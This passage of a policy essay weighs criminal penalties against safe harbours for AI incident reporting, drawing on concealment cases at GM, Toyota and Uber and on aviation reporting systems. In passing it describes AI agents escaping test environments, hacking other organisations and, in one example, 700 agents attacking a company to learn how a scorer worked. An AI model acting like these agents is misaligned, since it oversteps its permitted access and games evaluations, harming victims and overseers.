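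Honda agreed to civil penalties of $70 million, then the largest NHTSA had ever obtained, according to AutoInformed. Half was for unreported deaths and injuries, or about $20,000 for each, and the rest was for unreported warranty claims and customer campaigns. Nobody faced criminal charges. If Honda's explanation is true, the criminal offence could not have applied to the original errors, because nobody intended to mislead the government. An offence without an intent requirement, like the one in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, could have applied to them.

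### The Hide No Harm bill

Congress has considered punishing silence about safety risks more directly. The Hide No Harm Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2014 during the GM scandal, would have covered any company whose product, service or business practice posed a hidden and serious danger. Once a responsible executive actually knew of the danger, the company and the executive would have had 24 hours to tell a federal agency, and would also have had to warn employees and others at risk. An executive who knowingly failed to do so could have faced up to five years in prison.

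The bill never passed. According to Common Dreams, the car industry lobbied the following year to keep a highway bill free of the separate criminal penalties that Blumenthal and Senator Edward Markey wanted.

The Hide No Harm Act would have created a duty to speak, which section 1001 does not. But it would not have covered most of the AI incidents of 2026, because it defined a serious danger as an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also required actual knowledge, so an executive who had arranged not to hear about a danger would have had a defence.

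### Joe Sullivan and Uber

The best-known conviction of an individual for hiding a computer break-in is that of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In November 2016 hackers told the company they had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier Sullivan had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a previous breach at Uber.

Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected about the breach. A new chief executive disclosed it a year later and dismissed Sullivan.

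In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means actively concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting what had happened and cooperating.

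Sullivan's crime was concealing the breach while the FTC had an investigation open. Without that investigation, just failing to tell the FTC would not have been obstruction. A security chief at an AI developer could face similar charges for hiding a break-in while a federal agency was investigating the company, but not for merely failing to report one at any other time.

Sullivan's case seems to have frightened other security chiefs. In a 2024 survey for BlackFog, a security company, 70% of security leaders said that stories of colleagues being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job. Some have asked employers for insurance and a promise to pay their legal costs. Security chiefs also had in mind the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 lawsuit against the security chief of SolarWinds, a software company, over the company's public statements about security. The commission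 dropped that case in 2025.

These reactions show that prosecuting one executive can get the attention of a whole profession, which a corporate fine seldom does. It's unclear from them whether security chiefs now disclose more breaches. A security chief who fears prosecution might insist on telling the regulator, or might leave the decision to the company's lawyers and write less down. No published study seems to have measured which is more common.

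### How the concealment ended

The table compares the eight main cases. "Hidden for" is approximate, because companies often concealed several things over different periods.

| Company | Hidden for | What exposed it | Company paid in the criminal case | Individuals charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1 month | Video it had given to the regulator | $500,000 | None |
| EndoVascular | Up to 18 months | Anonymous letters from employees | $43.4m, plus $49m in a civil settlement | None named when it pleaded guilty |
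| Guidant | 22 months | A patient's doctors and a newspaper | $296m | None |
| Olympus | More than 2 years | Outbreaks in American hospitals and an investigation | $85m | One, who pleaded guilty |
| Toyota | 4 months for pedals, over 2 years for mats | A fatal crash, then pressure from the press and NHTSA | $1.2bn | None |
| General Motors | 20 months | A bereaved family's lawsuit | $900m | None |
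| ExThera | Not stated | Press coverage | $750,000, plus $5.7m in forfeiture | One, who agreed to plead guilty |
| Uber | 1 year | A new chief executive | Nothing | One, convicted by a jury |

None of the people who hid the problems in these eight cases came forward before someone else forced disclosure. The pressure came from outside the company in five cases, from employees at EndoVascular, and from a new chief executive at Uber who had not been involved. Cruise corrected its report only after California had suspended its permit.

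Most of the concealments also left physical evidence outside the companies, such as crashed cars and infected patients. An AI agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own computers leaves no comparable evidence outside the developer, so the developer could conceal the incident for much longer.

The largest fines were small compared with the companies' revenue. Toyota's $1.2 billion was about 0.5% of its annual revenue at the time, and GM's $900 million about 0.6%. Guidant's payment was nearly 4% of Boston Scientific's revenue. By this measure, only Guidant's payment exceeded the EU AI Act's limit on fines of 3% of turnover.

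Whether a penalty could deter depends on how it compares with the gain from hiding the problem and on the chance of getting caught, not on the company's revenue. Toyota paid roughly twelve times what its employees thought they had saved in 2007. But no carmaker had ever paid such a large penalty of that kind, so Toyota could hardly have expected it. GM's concealment had ended by the time Toyota settled, so the GM case is not evidence of whether Toyota's penalty deterred anyone.

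### Whether reporting improved afterwards

It is unclear whether the prosecutions made these companies more honest. Cruise reviewed its old crash reports and added missing details to four, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Olympus had to let an outside expert check its reporting system and report to the government for three years. These changes improved procedure, but the public can't easily judge the results. Toyota's monitor, for instance, could share non-public information only with prosecutors and the FBI.

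Two corporate groups offended again. Guidant lied about its defibrillators shortly after its subsidiary had pleaded guilty to lying about another device. GM's agreement ended in 2018, and five years later its subsidiary Cruise filed a false report. Prosecuting one part of a company evidently does not ensure candour in another. Different people ran these businesses, so the same managers did not necessarily ignore their own punishment.

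Steinzor reports that manufacturers recalled 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than in the previous three years combined. Toyota settled that year, and prosecutors began investigating GM. Fear of prosecution may have contributed to the rise in recalls, but so did GM's enormous recalls, defective airbags from the supplier Takata, and pressure from Congress. From 2019 to 2022, after the large Guidant and Olympus penalties, many reports from device makers still reached the FDA late.

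### Why prosecutions can't measure deterrence

A company appears in this record only if it hid something, somebody found out, and prosecutors thought they could prove it. The record therefore omits companies that considered hiding a defect but reported it for fear of prison, and companies that hid one successfully.

Court records can look identical whether a law deters many companies from hiding safety problems or none. For example, suppose two industries each have ten prosecutions, and one concealment in ten leads to a prosecution, so each industry has 100 concealments. In the first, 500 companies would have hidden a problem without a penalty, so the law has deterred 400 of them. In the second, only the same 100 would have done so, and the law has deterred nobody.

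The same selection distorts the patterns in the table. Companies that quickly correct a false report seldom face charges, so the cases that are prosecuted will tend to involve long concealments exposed by an outsider. Prosecutors also prefer cases with deaths or large sums of money. The companies settled, so most of the published facts come from statements their lawyers negotiated with the government.

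A change in the number of prosecutions would be hard to interpret. If an AI candour law produced five cases in its first year and one in its fifth, developers might have become more honest or better at hiding incidents, or prosecutors might have lost interest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent count of incidents from before and after the law took effect.

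## Blame, protection and learning

A candid incident report is often the best evidence both for preventing a repeat and against the person who wrote it. In the invented case of the weekend test, the most useful sentence an engineer could write might be "I saw on Friday that the network was open and left it until Monday." Other teams would learn from it to check the network before starting an agent, but a prosecutor would also learn that she knew about the danger and accepted it. If she writes "a configuration issue occurred" instead, she is safer, but other teams learn almost nothing.

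Aviation has dealt with this conflict for about fifty years. Its usual answer, known as just culture, is to punish people for hiding honest mistakes but not for making them.

### Separating the error from the concealment

GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, takes its definition of a just culture from the psychologist James Reason. In such a culture, people trust their organisation enough to report safety problems, and they know in advance which behaviour it won't accept. Reason thought the older "no-blame" culture had failed because it didn't deal with people who deliberately and repeatedly took dangerous risks. He added that aviation organisations generally judge only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events culpable, so most people should be able to report without fear.

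The policy treats the conduct and the reporting of it separately.

| | Reported promptly and truthfully | Hidden or misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No punishment | Punishment for hiding it |
| Recklessness or deliberate harm | Punishment for the conduct | Punishment for both |

Airlines have written this into their staff rules. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline most employees over errors they reported, but GAIN notes that the promise did not cover anyone who reported late, misrepresented the event or withheld critical details. British Airways told staff that they could face full disciplinary action if they discovered a safety incident and failed to report it.

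There is good reason to treat hiding a slip differently from making one. A threat of punishment can influence the decision to hide a slip, but it can't do much to prevent the slip itself, because nobody decides to make one. Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper on Dutch aviation law, finds no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. It also suggests that when someone breaks a rule for an understandable reason, failing to report it may deserve more blame than breaking it.

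The boundary between honest error and recklessness is harder to draw, because people who know how an event ended tend to think the outcome was obvious beforehand. Hudson reports that many workers saw the flowcharts meant to clarify the boundary as "ten ways to get sacked". He proposes that prosecutors and the industry agree on a public list of unacceptable acts, such as working drunk, that people can recognise as wrong at the time, whatever happens next. A list for AI developers might include switching off a monitor to meet a launch date. It would miss some cases, but an engineer could check it before writing her report.

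### The prosecution at Schiphol

In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 crossing the runway. They stopped in time and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and in 2002 a court convicted them but imposed no punishment. (The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) mentions only two employees.) The air traffic control agency, LVNL, was angry and thought prosecutors should have charged the agency instead of its staff.

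Controllers' incident reports fell by 50% over the years of the legal proceedings, according to *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker made the case one of the best-known examples of how prosecution can discourage reporting.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The 50% figure usually appears without the underlying counts, and accounts differ on when reporting fell. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, dates the fall from the prosecution in 2000, while SKYbrary also says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions two years later. The agency that supplied the information also strongly opposed the prosecution.

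The head of safety enhancement at Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, told FlightGlobal that he had not seen a similar fall across Europe. This rough comparison makes a Europe-wide cause unlikely and a Dutch one more plausible. It also suggests that one prosecution did little to frighten controllers in other countries.

If the figure is roughly right, prosecuting a near miss cut Dutch controllers' reports by about half, even though the court punished nobody. The journalist Julian Moxon reported that Eurocontrol cited the case as an example of how prosecution produces a "don't get caught" culture. The Dutch later introduced a judge who decides, with advice from an industry panel, whether a prosecutor may pursue such a case.

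### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and RaDonda Vaught

Two prosecutions in medicine caused similar alarm. In 2011 six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor treating him, of gross negligence manslaughter. She had been covering for absent colleagues on a day when the hospital's computer system failed.

Trainees have to write notes reflecting on their mistakes, and many doctors believed that prosecutors had used hers. Her defence organisation said that the notes were not part of the evidence before the jury, but by then many doctors were saying they would write less frankly. A 2018 government review led by Norman Williams recommended that the doctors' regulator lose its power to demand such notes.

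RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she gave a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake at once. The hospital dismissed her and reached a confidential settlement with the family. It should have reported the error to regulators but did not, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip in autumn 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

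Most of the evidence that these cases reduced reporting comes from opinion surveys and statements by professional bodies. Surveys taken during an uproar measure anger as well as intentions, and people don't always do what they say they will. Reports to the NHS's national incident database kept rising after Bawa-Garba's conviction, but this is only weak evidence that the cases didn't reduce reporting, because nurses file most of those reports and doctors were the ones who felt threatened.

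In all three cases, prosecutors charged people for making mistakes, not for hiding them. The cases are therefore evidence against criminalising error, but provide little direct evidence about a candour offence. In Tennessee, a law that punished concealment and protected honest reporters would have exposed the hospital to punishment and spared the nurse, the reverse of what happened. But an engineer who has read about Vaught may not trust a promise that only liars will be prosecuted, particularly if other criminal laws still apply to the mistake itself. Kentucky addressed that fear in 2024 by giving health workers immunity from prosecution for most errors, except for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

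### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark tried punishing silence and protecting reporters in the same law. In 2000 the chairman of the Danish controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers were not reporting incidents, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. The resulting law took effect in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes its main rules:

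- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports have to report specified incidents, and can be fined if they don't.
- Someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over the incident.
- Investigators must keep the reports confidential, and breaking that confidentiality is itself an offence. Freedom of information law does not apply to the reports.
- There is no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

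The law also gives people a reason to report before anyone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity only if she has reported it too. Each knows that the other has a legal duty to report, so staying silent is risky for both.

The immunity did not always prevent punishment. In late 2002 a private pilot went on trial for taking off with too little fuel and landing in a cornfield. The court would not let prosecutors rely on his report, but they found other evidence and he still had to pay a fine.

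Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who ran incident investigations at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, published the best-known figures. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after it, but by then they had to report many kinds of incident that had not been reportable before. Other writers often quote the sixty-fivefold increase as the effect of the law. A fairer comparison uses only reports of aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow, which controllers had to file under both systems. Those reports rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, roughly a threefold increase.

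Reports also rose across Denmark as a whole. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the increase in flight operations reports at more than 75%. Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, or about six for every ten aviation licences.

We can't tell from the threefold increase in reports which part of the law worked, because the duty, the fine, the immunity and the confidentiality all took effect together. Naviair also briefed its controllers extensively, increased its investigators from two to six and began telling people what had come of their reports. In October 2001, a Scandinavian Airlines jet bound for Copenhagen hit a small plane that had strayed onto a runway in Milan, killing 118 people. The crash probably made people in Danish aviation take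 runway incidents more seriously. Nobody independently counted incidents, but it seems unlikely that real near-collisions tripled over the same two years.

After the Milan crash, Danish officials checked the new reporting system and found that it already contained 40 reports of aircraft or vehicles entering runways by mistake. A task force looked for common causes in these reports, found confusing signs and lighting at Danish airports, and had them corrected where possible.

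### The American and European systems

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States protects people who report incidents but does not require anyone to report. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a hill on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976.

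A pilot who reports a violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid an FAA fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found that the pilot broke its rules in the previous five years. NASA removes names before adding reports to its public database.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. NASA also can't order an airline to fix anything, and once it has removed a reporter's name, nobody can ask that person further questions. The protection covers only FAA penalties, so a pilot could still face a lawsuit.

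ASRS also depends on the penalties it waives. A pilot who suspects that a controller saw her mistake has a reason to file a report, because otherwise she might lose her licence for a few months. If the FAA never punished violations, the waiver would give her no reason to report. "Protection alone" therefore works only where people already fear punishment for the underlying conduct and think someone might discover it.

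The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines compulsory reporting of aviation incidents with protection for staff. Pilots, controllers and others must report listed incidents within 72 hours, and may report anything else they consider dangerous. Employers may not use a report to punish the staff it concerns, except for wilful misconduct or an extremely serious disregard of an obvious risk. Airlines and other organisations must analyse these reports, send preliminary results within 30 days if they find a safety risk, and normally finish within three months.

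The protection is weaker against prosecutors. Governments must not take action over inadvertent violations that they know about only from a report, but the regulation leaves national criminal law in place. Determined prosecutors could therefore still bring a case like the one at Schiphol.

The effect of the regulation's protection on reporting is hard to measure. Reports by Belgian controllers rose by 62% between 2015 and 2016, but *Safety culture*, a page by the Belgian air traffic control company skeyes, attributes the rise partly to controllers having to report a wider range of incidents.

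The content of reports may be as informative as their number. *Reporting culture*, guidance from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, describes people reporting other organisations' failings first and their own only once some kind of just culture exists. If an AI developer's reports were all about faulty cloud services and careless contractors, a regulator should ask whether the developer was leaving out its own mistakes.

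### Pilots are not corporations

Critics have good reason to doubt that aviation's experience with forgiving pilots' mistakes applies to AI developers whose agents escape. A pilot risks her own life and usually makes her mistakes in seconds. A developer can spend months deciding how well to isolate its agents, makes money by moving faster, and mostly puts other people at risk.

Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a regulator extends this kind of leniency to a company. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, which had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. The programme required Southwest to ground the aircraft until it had inspected them, but an FAA supervisor let it make another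 1,451 flights first. Six turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

The obvious safeguard is to make protection depend on fixing the problem and to have someone outside the relationship between company and regulator check the fix. Southwest had not met the conditions for leniency, but the responsible official failed to enforce them. A safe harbour for AI developers would face the same risk, because only a few companies would use it and the same officials would deal with them every week.

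A more fundamental reply is that just culture was always meant mainly for individual staff rather than companies. A developer's engineers are in much the same position as pilots and controllers, because they see the incident first, may have contributed to it and could lose their jobs for saying so. A law could protect them from punishment for honest errors while holding the developer responsible for disclosure. LVNL wanted this division after Schiphol. Hudson describes newer versions of just culture that also have consequences for managers who make it hard for staff to report.

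Who receives the report also matters. Dekker and Laursen describe an organisation whose employees had to report incidents to their own line managers. They complied mainly because colleagues would otherwise discover and report the incidents, which could lead to worse punishment. The organisation then let employees report directly to separate safety staff. At an AI developer, such an arrangement would let an engineer report a failed test to someone other than the manager whose product launch depended on passing it.

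Another objection to confidentiality is that it can hide reports from victims as well as from the public. In Denmark the public sees only statistics and summaries, even for serious incidents. Without confidentiality, though, journalists can damage a reporting system. In 2000 a Swedish television channel broadcast a recording of an air traffic controller misunderstanding a pilot whose plane had been struck by lightning. The broadcast upset controllers across the country, but their reporting system, by then more than fifteen years old, survived fairly well.

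When an AI agent hacks an organisation, a law could require the developer to tell the organisation which systems the agent entered and what it took, while keeping the names of the developer's staff and the details of unfixed flaws confidential. The American state laws on AI incidents have so far adopted the confidentiality but not the duty to tell the victim.

### What a safe harbour could offer an AI developer

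GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Kolt and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that companies should not face legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. They also suggested something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they participated in good faith. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose the rest of its money even if no incident came to light.

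A safe harbour can remove at least three risks, and its value depends on which ones it removes. It could stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence, like the Danish law in the cornfield case. That would help an engineer who has to explain her own decisions, but would do less for a company whose logs contain the same facts. It could instead waive the regulator's penalties, as ASRS does. Or it could block lawsuits, which would give developers the strongest incentive to report but might leave victims to pay for the damage.

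A safe harbour from fines for developers who report incidents would currently make little difference in America, because the new state laws set no general penalty for having an incident. A developer deciding whether to report one is likely to worry more about lawsuits and customers than about a fine. A safe harbour would matter more in the EU, where a report could reveal that the developer had broken the AI Act's safety rules and expose it to a heavy fine.

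Protection from dismissal would probably help engineers more than protection from prosecution, because misconfiguring a test is rarely a crime. EU aviation law, which limits what employers can do with staff reports, offers a model. Under a similar rule, a developer could still retrain an engineer or move her to other work, as Naviair could with a controller who needed it, provided the purpose was safety.

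Lawyers and insurers can also prevent lessons from spreading. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks on American companies. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case a plaintiff obtained it. Some lawyers also kept findings from the company's own security staff and from its insurer. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but lawyers would have the same motive after an AI incident, and probably a stronger one if a criminal charge were possible. Liability policies also commonly forbid a company to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

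Insurers could also push companies towards reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, and that they share incident data with one another. The Closed Claims Project set a precedent by pooling data from medical malpractice claims to develop better practices. But a company would still worry about who else might read the forensic report, so the insurance payout would not remove the lawyers' objection.

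American law on transport accidents offers a partial solution. Plaintiffs seeking damages cannot use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, but they can use the facts its investigators establish. An AI law could similarly let victims use the agent's logs and the timeline while protecting the analysis of why staff made their decisions. Developers would then have less reason to avoid writing the analysis, and victims could still prove what happened.

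Trout and colleagues also want an anonymous, voluntary database, modelled on ASRS and housed at NIST, the federal standards institute. This would suit the thousands of companies that use agents better than the few that develop the most capable ones. Anonymity works for pilots because many of them fly the same route, but readers would recognise the developer behind an anonymous report that 700 agents had attacked another company to find out how a scorer worked.

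### Four ways to design the law

A legislature could combine penalties and protection in several ways, and the table compares the likely effect of four of them on each step of an incident report. "Penalty" means a criminal penalty for knowingly hiding or falsifying an incident, and "protection" means a safe harbour for prompt and truthful reports. The entries are judgements, because no government has tested these combinations against one another.

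| Design | Detecting | Recognising | Reporting on time | Describing truthfully and fully | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | Harms, since finding an incident creates a legal risk | Little effect | Helps | Deters lies but encourages guarded wording | Harms if staff write less down |
| Penalty with protection | Less harm, since reporting a discovery costs less | Helps, since doubtful cases are safer to report | Helps most | Helps if dishonest reports lose protection | Helps |
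| Protection alone | Little effect | Helps | Helps only with willing reporters | Helps only with willing reporters | Helps, but from an incomplete set of incidents |
| Penalty with a duty to investigate | Helps most | Helps if investigators must classify what they find | Helps | Deters lies and uncovers more facts, but wording stays guarded | Mixed |

Suppose the engineer in the invented case has not yet opened the weekend's logs. If the law relies on a penalty alone, her managers have some reason to leave them unopened. If she opens them and finds the break-in, the penalty gives the company a strong reason to report it, but its lawyers will probably remove the sentence about Friday. The report will then be on time and accurate, but not very useful to anyone else running such tests.

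Adding protection gives the company a reason to leave the sentence in, if the protection covers the risks its lawyers fear. It would also make the engineer more willing to raise a doubtful case. Denmark comes closest to this design and has the most encouraging figures, though its penalty for not reporting was only a fine and those who reported were mostly individuals.

With protection alone, the result depends on the company she works for. A developer that already wanted to report would do so sooner and in more detail, but one that expected to lose a $500 million contract would stay silent, because a safe harbour can't replace the contract and it would face no penalty for hiding the incident. ASRS shows that a voluntary system can collect an enormous number of useful reports, but it can't show what people didn't report.

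A duty to investigate is the only one of these measures that directly requires someone to examine the logs. This is a considerable advantage because incidents were often detected late in 2026. Without protection, however, the developer would be collecting evidence against itself and would have a strong incentive to do the minimum. It might search for the incidents on the official list and record that it had found one, without investigating why the network was open.

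Governments can also combine the last two measures. According to GAIN, New Zealand required aviation organisations to investigate their own serious incidents and report within 90 days on the causes and what they had done to prevent another. Officials generally could not use those reports to prosecute, unless the information was false or someone had caused unnecessary danger. The regulator still thought many people hesitated to report, because carelessness was an offence and they could not be sure officials would always be lenient.

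An AI law that combined them would need two deadlines. If protection lasted for three days after discovery, a developer could keep it available for months by delaying its search of the logs. A fixed date for reviewing each batch of logs would prevent that. The three days could then start when the review found something or when it was due, whichever came first.
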